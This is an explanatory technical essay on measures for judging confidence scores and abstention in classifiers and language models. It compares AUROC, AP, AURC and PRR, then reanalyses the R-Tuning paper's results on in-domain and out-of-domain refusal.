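Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, constructed models for which the comparison gives the wrong result. They trained a 100-layer DenseNet network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on 10,000 images. They then counted its *m* least confident correct predictions as wrong, leaving every confidence score unchanged. The altered models are worse by design, because at any confidence threshold each accepts the same images as the original and gets at least as many wrong.

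| Predictions made wrong | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR, errors as positives (%) | AURC (%), lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.30 | 93.71 | 43.36 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.10 | 94.17 | 52.36 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.30 | 95.80 | 72.80 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.30 | 98.08 | 91.64 | 0.605 |

AUROC and AUPR both improve as the model gets worse, and only AURC ranks the models correctly. Spoiling 20 of 10,000 predictions raised AUPR by nine points.

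The same thing happens to model C from the ten-answer examples, whose correct answers are at ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If the answer at rank 10 were wrong instead, base accuracy would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. But AUROC would rise from 0.80 to 1, because that answer is the only correct one ranked below any wrong answers and so accounts for every misordered pair. AP would also rise to 1, from 0.90 with correct answers as positives and from 0.71 with errors as positives. AURC would worsen slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26.

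Jaeger and colleagues point out that training a classifier and its confidence score together may unintentionally lower accuracy by adding mistakes that are easy to detect, which raises AUROC. These mistakes can inflate average precision with errors as the positive class just as much. That measure typically peaks at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many mistakes, so an experimenter who used it to decide when to stop training would stop far too early.

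### Average precision and error rates

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) reports this problem in ordinary models. The paper compares single image classifiers with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of 100 networks trained from different random starting points. On all three datasets, the ensemble made fewer errors but had a lower AUPR for detecting them, as the figures below show. The last column gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), the measure the paper proposes instead.

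| Dataset | Model | Error rate (%) | AUPR, errors as positives (%) | PRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | single network | 8.0 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ensemble | 6.2 | 43.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | single network | 30.4 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ensemble | 26.3 | 67.2 | 75.0 |
| TinyImageNet | single network | 41.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 |
| TinyImageNet | ensemble | 36.6 | 76.5 | 73.8 |

When errors are the positive class, a model that makes more errors has a higher baseline AUPR. Malinin and colleagues observe that differences in AUPR between models on the same dataset were typically about as large as the differences in error rate. AUPR still depended partly on the confidence scores. On CIFAR-100, two models had the same error rate of 28.0% but AUPRs of 68.1% and 60.1%. The model with the higher AUPR also had the higher PRR, 73.1% to 63.7%.

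The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) assumes that a system hands its least confident answers to a person who always answers correctly. It uses a curve of the error rate over the whole test set against the share of answers handed over. The curve starts at the model's own error rate, *r*, and ends at zero. Handing over answers at random gives a straight line on average, while a perfect ranking, which puts every wrong answer first, reaches zero at a share of *r*. PRR is the area between the random line and the model's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve.

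For answers that are simply right or wrong, PRR turns out to be AUROC on a different scale. Let *u* be the share of answers handed over, *E* the share of all errors among them and *F* the share of all correct answers among them. The remaining error rate is *r*(1 − *E*), and the random line has area *r*/2 beneath it, so the area between the two is

$$r\left(\int_0^1 E\,du-\tfrac12\right)$$

Since *u* = *rE* + (1 − *r*)*F*, the integral splits into two parts:

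$$\int_0^1 E\,du=r\int E\,dE+(1-r)\int E\,dF=\frac r2+(1-r)\,\text{AUROC}$$

The second part uses the fact that *E* plotted against *F* is the ROC curve with errors as positives, which has the same area as the usual one. Substituting gives an area of *r*(1 − *r*)(AUROC − ½). A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and an area of *r*(1 − *r*)/2, so

$$\text{PRR}=2\,\text{AUROC}-1$$

The single network's PRR of 72.5% on CIFAR-100 therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 86%, and the ensemble's PRR of 75.0% corresponds to 87.5%. Malinin and colleagues recommend PRR because, unlike AUPR, it does not depend on classification performance. AUROC has the same advantage. PRR can also use graded marks, such as scores for translation quality, whereas AUROC needs a cut-off between good and bad.

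PRR also inherits AUROC's weakness. By this formula, the PRR of Ding's spoiled networks would rise from 87% to 96%.

### The reply from 484 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, defended AUROC against Ding and colleagues. They called the construction artificial because a network that changed its prediction for an image would be unlikely to keep exactly the same confidence. That is a fair reason to expect the problem to be rare, but it doesn't show that the problem can't arise.

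They also argued that the altered model has better uncertainty estimates. If an experimenter keeps changing low-confidence correct predictions to wrong ones, every remaining correct prediction eventually has higher confidence than every wrong one. A user can then set a confidence threshold that accepts only correct predictions.

This second argument seems mistaken, because the original model makes the same predictions above that threshold with the same confidence. The altered version of model C is right on its four most confident answers and wrong on the rest. The original is right on the same four, so accepting only those gives 100% accuracy with either version. The original also gets one more question right when it has to answer all ten, so a user gains nothing from the altered version's higher AUROC.

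Galil and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. They tested 484 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mainly using the highest output probability as the confidence score. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.03. The model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. If AUROC generally favored inaccurate models, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

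However, the overall figure combines strong correlations in opposite directions. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 among 20 models of one architecture, ViT, but −0.68 among 28 XCiT models and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 models. Depending on the architecture, an engineer choosing between two versions could therefore find that the more accurate one nearly always had the higher AUROC or usually had the lower one. The correlations don't explain why. The larger XCiT models may have had worse confidence scores, or they may have eliminated the errors that were easy to detect and kept the hard ones.

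Ding and colleagues proved that AUROC can rise when a system gets strictly worse. Galil and colleagues showed that high AUROC did not generally go with low accuracy in a large collection of real models. These findings are compatible, but neither resolves Ashukha's objection, which is about what a gap between two particular models means. A correlation across hundreds of models can't show how much of that gap comes from better confidence scores.

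Ashukha and colleagues do allow models to be compared by their AUROC for detecting images from unseen classes. Across the same 484 models, the rank correlation between that AUROC and a model's AUROC for detecting its own errors was only 0.43. Choosing the model that best detects unseen classes would often mean missing the one that best detects its own errors.

### Whether the choice of measure matters for language models

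*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shares two authors with that reply. It tests more than 50 language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on SALT, a benchmark of long answers that a program can check piece by piece. The six main tasks include multiplying matrices, translating DNA sequences and predicting the output of Python functions. Each entry in a matrix, for example, counts as a separate answer with its own confidence score.

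Amit and colleagues found that the rank correlation between AUROC and PRR on SALT was nearly perfect when they pooled the pieces from all outputs, and high when they compared only pieces of the same output. They cite similar results for short answers. One earlier study found correlations of 0.90 on GSM8K (school mathematics), 0.96 on SciQ (science questions) and 0.98 on TriviaQA (general knowledge). Another found an average of 0.96 over four datasets.

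This agreement is expected from the formula above, because with right-or-wrong labels the original PRR must rank results exactly as AUROC does. A correlation below 1 points to a difference in the calculation, such as graded marks, the handling of ties or another definition of the rejection curve. If the curve shows the error rate among the accepted answers instead of across the whole test set, the ratio gives more weight to the top of the ranking, as AP does. Model C then scores 0.77 and model D 0.60, whereas the original definition gives C 0.60 and D 0.68. Two papers that both report "PRR" may therefore rank the same methods differently.

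The high correlations between AUROC and PRR also don't resolve the objection to comparing different models. Both measures use the same labels, so both are higher for a model whose errors are easier to detect.

One study's result on the choice of measure is less reassuring. It concerns function calling, in which a language model writes a command for another program to run, such as a bank transfer or a database query. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and compared each command with a reference answer. When they computed confidence only from tokens that affect the command's meaning, the score's ability to separate right commands from wrong ones stayed essentially unchanged. Calibration improved, and so did the score's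 usefulness for abstention, by a smaller margin.

An experimenter who reported only AUROC would have seen almost no benefit. This can happen because AUROC weights every misordered pair equally, while the benefit of abstaining depends on which answers the system withholds and how harmful each mistake is.

Combining several tasks in one test can also change the order of methods. Ye and colleagues computed AUROC for four kinds of request, which differed in whether the model had to choose among several functions and whether it had to make several calls. They then pooled all four. These are averages over the eight models:

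| Confidence score | One function, one call | Several functions, one call | One function, several calls | Several functions, several calls | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Average over tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Sum over tokens | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
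| Answer length only | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The average over tokens beats the least probable token on every kind of request but falls just behind it on the pooled set. Its AUROC is lower on the pooled set than on any single kind, while the AUROC for answer length is higher on the pooled set than on any single kind. The differences are small, with a typical standard error of 0.03 for one model on the pooled set, but their direction makes sense. Pooling adds pairs in which the right command comes from one kind of request and the wrong one from another. If requests for several calls produce longer commands that are more often wrong, length helps to order those pairs, and averaging over tokens removes the information about length.

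A pooled AUROC over trained and untrained domains may lie outside the range of the two separate values, so it can't replace them. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because pooled accuracy is always the weighted average of the accuracies on the separate domains.

### When better answers lower AUROC

The most important comparison for the older dispute is between models that reason before answering and models that don't. Amit and colleagues paired models of the same architecture and size, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason. The reasoning models produced a much larger share of correct pieces but were worse at ranking correct pieces above wrong ones. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its reasoning had the same two effects, but smaller.

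The size of the fall in AUROC is uncertain. In the main analysis, correct pieces rise by 78.2% and AUROC falls by 23.3%, both in relative terms. In a further analysis in the same paper, the median loss in AUROC is about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for reasoning prompts and 11.6% for the two combined.

Amit and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their own errors. They may be right, but AUROC can also fall when reasoning only corrects a wrong answer, as in the reverse of Ding's construction. The altered model C has four correct answers at the top and an AUROC of 1. If reasoning corrects the answer at rank 10 without changing any confidence scores, accuracy rises to 0.5 and the user is better off, but AUROC falls to 0.80.

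Reasoning could plausibly have this effect on a large scale. If it corrects mostly low-confidence mistakes, most of the remaining ones will have high confidence, which makes them the hardest to detect. Recomputing AUROC for both models on only the pieces that both got right or both got wrong could separate the two explanations. The labels would then be identical, so any remaining gap would come from the confidence scores. This test would leave out every piece that reasoning had corrected, so its results would need to be reported alongside the full results.

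Amit and colleagues found no evident relationship between the share of correct pieces and AUROC across all the models on SALT. Similarly, among the image classifiers, the overall correlation between accuracy and AUROC was near zero, although the two were closely related within some families. The matched pairs are a better guide for an experimenter comparing a model before and after training, and they suggest that AUROC can fall because training worked.

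A person or a program has to judge whether a language model's free-text answer is right, and those judgements can be wrong, a further difficulty that image classifiers mostly avoid. Amit and colleagues show that random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong and the two classes are the same size, AUROC is expected to fall by about *e*(2 × AUROC − 1). With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 1 is measured as 0.90, a true 0.80 as 0.74 and a true 0.60 as 0.58. If the error rate is the same for every model, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. If a judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers, perhaps because they are longer or more loosely worded, the order may change too.

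### What each alternative holds fixed

Ding et al. and Jaeger et al. both recommend AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage. Turning right answers into wrong ones can't improve a model's AURC, because each change raises the error rate at some levels of coverage and lowers it at none. Jaeger et al. regard preventing and detecting errors as parts of one job, and want a single score for both. Ding et al. prove that when two models have the same accuracy, one model's ROC curve is never below the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve is never above the other's. In those cases, AURC and AUROC rank the two models the same way.

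Ashukha and colleagues suggest a similar measure, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected. They prefer this curve to one of accuracy against the confidence threshold because two models can have very different ranges of confidence, so the same threshold can reject very different numbers of inputs.

The drawback of AURC is that base accuracy can outweigh everything else. In an example from Galil and colleagues, EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but can't reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% whenever it answers fewer than half the questions. Someone who needed 95% accuracy would therefore choose the wrong model if they relied on AURC.

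They add an invented example. One stock forecaster is right 95% of the time and attaches the same confidence to every forecast. Another is right 40% of the time but always has higher confidence when it is right. The second has perfect confidence scores, yet the first has the better AURC. (Galil and colleagues give 0.05 and 0.12. Integrating the second forecaster's curve gives 0.23, which does not affect the order.)

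Excess AURC is a model's AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of base accuracy. Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although Jaeger and colleagues describe it as essentially a pure ranking measure. Galil and colleagues show this with two models that each give all their answers the same confidence, and so don't rank them at all. The model with 80% accuracy has an excess AURC of 0.178, and the one with 20% accuracy has 0.318.

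With many test questions and base accuracy π, a random ranking has an AURC of 1 − π and a perfect one 1 − π + π ln π. The excess AURC of a random ranking is the difference, −π ln π, which is 0.18 at 80% accuracy, rises to a maximum of 0.37 at 37% accuracy and falls to 0.23 at 10%. Below 37% accuracy, the measure therefore favours the less accurate of two models that rank at random, whereas Galil and colleagues take their example to show that it favours accurate models. On a hard new domain, a model with useless confidence scores could improve its excess AURC by getting more questions wrong.

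Dividing AUPR by its base rate is a simpler correction. A random ranking then scores about 1 whatever the base rate, but a perfect one scores 1/π, where π is now the share of positives, so the maximum is higher when positives are rarer. On CIFAR-100 the correction reverses the order that troubled Malinin and colleagues, giving the single network 2.30 and the ensemble 2.56. But the ensemble's maximum was also higher, at 3.80 compared with 3.29 for the single network. The rescaled AP from the mathematics above, which fixes both the random and the perfect score, still puts the single network slightly ahead, 0.57 to 0.55.

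The ratio of AP to base accuracy can also mislead when a model moves to a new domain. Suppose base accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and AP, with correct answers as positives, falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.67, which looks like an improvement, but rescaled AP falls from 0.50 to 0.29.

A penalty-based score reflects base accuracy and makes the weighting of wrong answers and abstentions explicit. In the simplest version, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and *c* for an abstention. The score is the average penalty per question, and lower is better. If the confidence scores are calibrated, a model minimizes its expected penalty by answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. The score is then easy to interpret for anyone who can say how bad a mistake is compared with an abstention.

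The alternatives give these results for the four models with ten answers each. Each cost is the lowest that any threshold could achieve on those ten answers, whereas a deployed system must fix its threshold beforehand.

| Model | Base accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | PRR | AP ÷ base accuracy | Cost, *c* = 0.25 | Cost, *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
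| B | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Model A has the best AURC, although its confidence scores are barely better than chance. Model B scores best on the three measures designed to remove the effect of base accuracy. Model C has the lowest total penalty when the penalty for abstaining is a quarter of the penalty for a mistake. When that ratio is 0.6, Model A has the lowest total penalty because it can then answer everything.

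AURC and the cost score measure the whole system, so either can improve because the model learned more or because its confidence scores got better. PRR and AUROC don't change if only the proportion of right answers changes, but they do change if the model makes different kinds of mistakes. None of these measures can isolate the quality of the confidence scores when two models answer differently. To do that, an experimenter has to compare the scores on the same answers.

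## The R-Tuning experiment on trained and untrained domains

Researchers who score abstention on unseen domains with average precision (AP) are largely following *R-Tuning*, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2023 and presented at the language processing conference NAACL in June 2024. Zhang and colleagues took the measure from object detection in images. Their main conclusion was that refusal is a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. The paper reports AP, accuracy and coverage on the same datasets, and which model scores best often depends on the measure.

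### Training a model to say it is unsure

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to give the correct answer to every training question, including questions about facts it never learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model to guess. In their method, the original model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set. Each training example contains the question, the correct answer, and a prompt asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the question is in the certain set and "I am unsure" if it is in the uncertain set.

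The answer in these examples is always correct, even when "I am unsure" follows it, because the label records only whether the original model knew the answer. A model could therefore learn when to write "unsure" by recognising difficult questions, without learning to check its own answers.

For the AP results, R-Tuning's confidence score combines the probabilities of the answer and of "sure", but neither the paper nor the instructions published with its code give the weights. The ordinary fine-tuned model's score is the answer probability alone, so a difference in AP between the two models can come from the training, the extra term in the score, or both.

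The paper also tests two variants. R-Tuning-R replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", which produces a model that either answers or refuses. R-Tuning-U sorts the training questions without using the correct answers. It has the original model answer each question ten times, computes the entropy of the answers, and labels the most uncertain half "unsure".

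Zhang and colleagues used 25,133 factual questions from ParaRel, covering 31 domains. They treated the first 15 domains as in-domain and split those questions into 5,575 for training and 5,584 for testing. The other 16 domains gave 13,974 out-of-domain test questions. MMLU gave 2,448 training questions, 2,439 in-domain test questions and 9,155 out-of-domain test questions. The base models were OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B.

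### Average precision on new subjects

These are the AP scores, in percent, with correct answers as positives:

| Dataset | Model | R-Tuning, in-domain | Ordinary, in-domain | R-Tuning, out-of-domain | Ordinary, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 3B | 93.23 | 92.89 | 69.41 | 68.42 |
| ParaRel | 7B | 93.64 | 93.32 | 74.61 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel | 13B | 94.44 | 94.00 | 77.30 | 64.12 |
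| MMLU | 3B | 24.96 | 24.19 | 24.75 | 26.08 |
| MMLU | 7B | 59.05 | 58.16 | 68.69 | 66.38 |
| MMLU | 13B | 68.87 | 51.93 | 77.41 | 67.38 |

R-Tuning has the higher AP in all six in-domain comparisons and in four of the six out-of-domain ones. On ParaRel, it always leads by less than half a point in-domain, but out-of-domain it ranges from 3.5 points behind to 13.2 points ahead. In-domain AP would have been almost useless for predicting which method would do better on new subjects.

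R-Tuning's largest out-of-domain lead over the ordinary model, with the 13B model on ParaRel, comes more from a drop in the ordinary model's AP than from a rise in R-Tuning's. Between 7B and 13B, R-Tuning's AP rises by 2.7 points and the ordinary model's falls by 14. AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so the drop shows a worse ranking rather than the poor calibration that Zhang and colleagues suggest.

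### Accuracy when the model may refuse

The paper's appendix gives accuracy and coverage for R-Tuning-R, the variant that either answers or refuses. The last two columns describe the model before any fine-tuning, first on all the questions and then only on those that R-Tuning-R answered. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Model | R-Tuning-R, selective accuracy | R-Tuning-R, coverage | Ordinary, base accuracy | Original, base accuracy | Original, on questions R-Tuning-R answered |
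|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 3B | 82.79 | 44.65 | 60.58 | 36.23 | 71.48 |
| ParaRel, in-domain | 7B | 85.95 | 44.11 | 63.72 | 37.79 | 72.23 |
| ParaRel, in-domain | 13B | 87.06 | 44.00 | 66.53 | 41.53 | 78.51 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 3B | 44.04 | 40.80 | 38.68 | 30.18 | 46.73 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 7B | 69.54 | 28.07 | 43.38 | 34.44 | 63.09 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 13B | 76.13 | 30.16 | 41.82 | 34.48 | 68.99 |
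| MMLU, in-domain | 3B | 21.99 | 5.79 | 21.12 | 21.22 | 18.44 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 7B | 46.35 | 9.56 | 33.25 | 26.77 | 41.20 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 13B | 57.47 | 42.52 | 42.97 | 41.41 | 55.54 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 3B | 24.55 | 2.41 | 23.93 | 25.44 | 27.27 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 7B | 55.56 | 12.96 | 38.56 | 31.09 | 44.01 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 13B | 67.31 | 48.32 | 51.19 | 47.60 | 62.53 |

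With LLaMA-7B on the new ParaRel domains, ordinary fine-tuning has the higher AP, 78.08 to 74.61. R-Tuning-R has the higher accuracy, 69.54% to 43.38%, but it answered only 28% of the questions, while the ordinary model answered all of them. Per 1,000 questions, R-Tuning-R gives 195 right answers and 86 wrong ones and refuses the other 719, while the ordinary model gives 434 right answers and 566 wrong ones. On the penalty-based score, R-Tuning-R is better if the penalty for an abstention is less than about two thirds of the penalty for a mistake.

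A fairer comparison would let the ordinary model abstain too, keeping only its most confident 28% of answers. The paper doesn't report the ordinary model's accuracy at that coverage, and its AP and base accuracy are consistent with anything from 52% to nearly 100%. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, the ordinary 7B model would be about 80% accurate at that coverage, ahead of R-Tuning-R. By the same rough estimate, the ordinary 13B model would be about 64% accurate at 30% coverage, behind R-Tuning-R's 76%. The apparent conflict between accuracy and AP at 7B may therefore come entirely from the difference in coverage. A direct test has to match coverage, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*.

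The same problem affects a comparison between two methods that both refuse. In an extra experiment on ParaRel, *R-Tuning* tries "min-loss" training, which trains the model on whichever is easier for it to produce, the correct answer or an expression of uncertainty. The 7B model trained this way reaches 55.52% accuracy out-of-domain, 14 points below R-Tuning-R. Zhang and colleagues count this as a worse result, although they acknowledge a trade-off between accuracy and answer rate. The min-loss model answered 49% of the questions, so it gave 273 correct answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 195 for R-Tuning-R. The two accuracies alone can't show which model is better at deciding when to refuse.

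The original model's results avoid the difficulty of comparing different answers, because the same model produced all of them and only the set of questions changes. If R-Tuning-R had refused at random, the original model would be about as accurate on the accepted questions as on the full set. On the new ParaRel domains, the original LLaMA-13B was right on 34.48% of all questions and on 68.99% of those that R-Tuning-R accepted. After training on 15 domains, R-Tuning-R therefore tended to accept questions from 16 other domains that the original model was more likely to get right.

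The odds formula above converts these figures into TPR/FPR for the original model's answers, where a ratio of 1 means that the refusals carry no information. On ParaRel, the ratio falls from 5.1 in-domain to 4.2 out-of-domain with the 13B model, from 4.3 to 3.3 with the 7B model and from 4.4 to 2.0 with the 3B model. The 7B and 13B models also answered a smaller share of the out-of-domain questions, which usually raises the ratio, so their decline would probably be larger at equal coverage. On MMLU, the ratios are much lower but hardly change, staying at 1.8 with the 13B model and falling from 1.9 to 1.7 with the 7B model. The 3B model did about as well as guessing on MMLU, and its refusals had almost no value.

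### How much of the change in average precision comes from base accuracy

With LLaMA-13B on MMLU, R-Tuning's AP is higher on the subjects it didn't train on (77.41) than on those it did (68.87). The untrained half of MMLU was also easier, which by itself raises AP, so the higher score isn't enough to show that the model's uncertainty estimates are better there. The original model answered 47.60% of the out-of-domain questions correctly and 41.41% of the in-domain ones, and the ordinary fine-tuned model 51.19% and 42.97%.

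The published figures are enough to compute rescaled AP for the ordinary models, and they also allow a stricter check. Suppose the ROC curve stays the same and only base accuracy changes, from π to π′. The odds of being right are then multiplied by the same factor, *κ*, at every threshold:

$$\kappa=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},\qquad \text{precision}'=\frac{\kappa\,\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}+\kappa\,\text{precision}}$$

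Because AP is an average of precisions and the second formula curves upwards when base accuracy falls, applying the formula to the old AP gives a minimum for the new one. When base accuracy rises, the formula curves downwards and gives a maximum. For the ordinary 7B model on ParaRel, the odds of a right answer fall from 1.76 to 0.77, so *κ* is 0.44. If the model still ranked its answers equally well, its AP could fall from 93.32 in-domain to no lower than 85.9. The measured value is 78.08, so the ranking must have become worse as well.

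The rescaled scores and limits in this table are estimates from the published figures and don't appear in the paper. They assume that each accuracy and AP describe the same set of answers.

| Dataset | Ordinary model | Rescaled AP, in-domain | Rescaled AP, out-of-domain | Out-of-domain AP if only base accuracy changed (%) | Measured out-of-domain AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 3B | 0.82 | 0.48 | at least 84.3 | 68.42 |
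| ParaRel | 7B | 0.82 | 0.61 | at least 85.9 | 78.08 |
| ParaRel | 13B | 0.82 | 0.38 | at least 85.0 | 64.12 |
| MMLU | 3B | 0.04 | 0.03 | at most 27.3 | 26.08 |
| MMLU | 7B | 0.37 | 0.45 | at most 63.7 | 66.38 |
| MMLU | 13B | 0.16 | 0.33 | at most 60.1 | 67.38 |

On ParaRel, all three ordinary models rank their answers worse on the new domains, and lower base accuracy can't fully explain the drop. On MMLU, the 7B and 13B models rank their answers better on the untrained subjects than on the trained ones. Easier questions therefore don't fully explain these two models' higher out-of-domain AP, though the rescaling can't show why their ranking is better there. Perhaps the in-domain half contains more questions that these models get wrong with high confidence.

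Base accuracy also explains little of the AP gap between the ordinary 7B and 13B models on the new ParaRel domains. The models answered similar shares of the questions correctly, 43.38% and 41.82%, but their APs were 78.08 and 64.12. If the 7B model had the 13B model's base accuracy and kept its own ROC curve, its AP would still be at least 77.0. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from how the models order their answers. In-domain, both models have a rescaled AP of 0.82, so the 13B model's ordering is worse only on the new domains.

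Rescaling changes which ordinary model looks better on the untrained half of MMLU. The 13B model has the higher AP, 67.38 to 66.38, but the 7B model has the higher rescaled score, 0.45 to 0.33. The 13B model answers more questions correctly but is worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones.

The paper does not report base accuracy for R-Tuning itself, but it does for R-Tuning-U, in a comparison with an ordinary model that answers ten times and uses the share of agreeing answers as its confidence. On the trained half of MMLU, the 7B R-Tuning-U model has an AP of 64.69, compared with 58.16 for the ordinary model that answers once. This lead almost disappears after rescaling (0.39 to 0.37), because R-Tuning-U got 41.86% of the questions right and the ordinary model 33.25%. On the untrained half, R-Tuning-U has the higher AP (67.70 to 66.38) but the lower rescaled score (0.40 to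 0.45). With the 13B model on the new ParaRel domains, R-Tuning-U keeps a large lead after rescaling (0.63 to 0.38).

R-Tuning-U's AP with the 13B model also rises from 66.00 on the trained half of MMLU to 72.66 on the untrained half. The change in base accuracy alone could have raised AP as high as 74.3, so this rise isn't evidence of a better ranking. On ParaRel, its AP falls from 95.39 to 80.87, but lower base accuracy alone would have left it at 89.1 or more. Training on uncertainty labels therefore didn't prevent the ranking of answers from getting worse on new ParaRel domains, although R-Tuning-U's 13B model lost much less than the ordinary one.

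The paper doesn't report AUROC in the main tables or the appendix, though it would have made most of these estimates unnecessary. The appendix does report expected calibration error for R-Tuning-U and for the ordinary model that answers ten times. R-Tuning-U has the lower error in all twelve comparisons. But on ParaRel, its calibration error rises when the domain changes, roughly doubling from 0.064 to 0.124 with the 13B model and tripling from 0.018 to 0.054 with the 3B model. Its confidence falls on the new domains, but by less than its accuracy. With the 13B model, average confidence drops from 77% to 61%, while accuracy drops from 70% to 48%.

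### Training on five datasets together

The five training datasets in the multi-task experiment were ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents), and WiCE and FEVER, in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. These are the AP scores in percent, with the higher value of each pair in bold:

| Test set | 3B: R-Tuning | 3B: ordinary | 7B: R-Tuning | 7B: ordinary | 13B: R-Tuning | 13B: ordinary |
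|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | **69.79** | 69.62 | 77.45 | **77.91** | **77.69** | 72.67 |
| MMLU | 24.38 | **24.39** | 54.19 | **63.88** | 73.81 | **74.95** |
| WiCE | 56.74 | **61.05** | 55.02 | **65.47** | **71.12** | 67.17 |
| HotpotQA | **46.54** | 36.90 | **57.57** | 41.92 | **57.99** | 44.76 |
| FEVER | **94.22** | 85.38 | **93.30** | 88.24 | **95.23** | 94.99 |
| HaluEval (out-of-domain) | **73.85** | 72.11 | **77.17** | 76.22 | **80.36** | 75.73 |

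The paper says that R-Tuning "consistently outperforms" the baselines on both in-domain and out-of-domain tasks. R-Tuning does outperform them on HaluEval at all three model sizes, but it loses six of the fifteen in-domain comparisons, including two by about ten points each, with the 7B model on MMLU and WiCE.

The claim is accurate for the average over the five in-domain datasets, which the paper plots in its main figure. With the 7B model, though, the averages are nearly equal, at 67.51 for R-Tuning and 67.48 for ordinary training. R-Tuning's gain of almost 16 points on HotpotQA offsets most of its losses on other datasets. By this measure, ordinary training would be better for a 7B model used on multiple-choice questions.

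On HaluEval, R-Tuning leads by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The paper gives no base accuracy for HaluEval, so these scores can't be rescaled. If about half the answers were right, an improvement of two or three points in base accuracy could alone account for the two smaller leads. Accuracy differences of that size are common in the paper's other results, where R-Tuning-U is sometimes more than seven points more accurate than the model it is compared with.

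HaluEval is also a weak test of new material, because its question-answering part is built from HotpotQA, the one of the five training datasets on which R-Tuning gained most. Some of the test questions may have been in the training data.

### Whether refusal is a "meta-skill"

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that the ability does not depend on a particular task and improves when a model trains on several. The first claim has some support. On ParaRel and MMLU subjects it had not trained on, the questions R-Tuning-R answered were easier for the original model than the ones it refused. But those questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and had the same format. To support the second claim, the paper would need to compare a model trained on one dataset with a model trained on five, using the same unseen test. It reports HaluEval scores only for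 training on all five.

The refusals may also reflect how hard a question is in general. When Zhang and colleagues put the training questions to GPT-3.5, its answers usually varied more on the "uncertain" set than on the "certain" one. For the sets that LLaMA-13B produced from ParaRel, the average entropy of GPT-3.5's answers was 0.744 on the uncertain set and 0.436 on the certain set. There are exceptions, including FEVER with the 3B model, where the order reverses. A sense of which questions are hard for most models could well carry over to new subjects and would be useful, but it is a more limited ability than detecting one's own mistakes.

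Two of the paper's results on stated certainty are relevant here. In the first, R-Tuning-U assigned a probability of "sure" to its own answers and to those of the ordinary model that answers ten times. With the 13B model on the new ParaRel domains, its own answers were right 48.40% of the time and the other model's 40.77%, but the average probability of "sure" was almost identical, at 61.21% and 61.10%. Zhang and colleagues stress that this average was higher for R-Tuning-U's own answers in every comparison. But the differences are never more than two points, which suggests that the stated certainty depends mainly on the question. Many of the answers were presumably the same, which would also keep the averages close.

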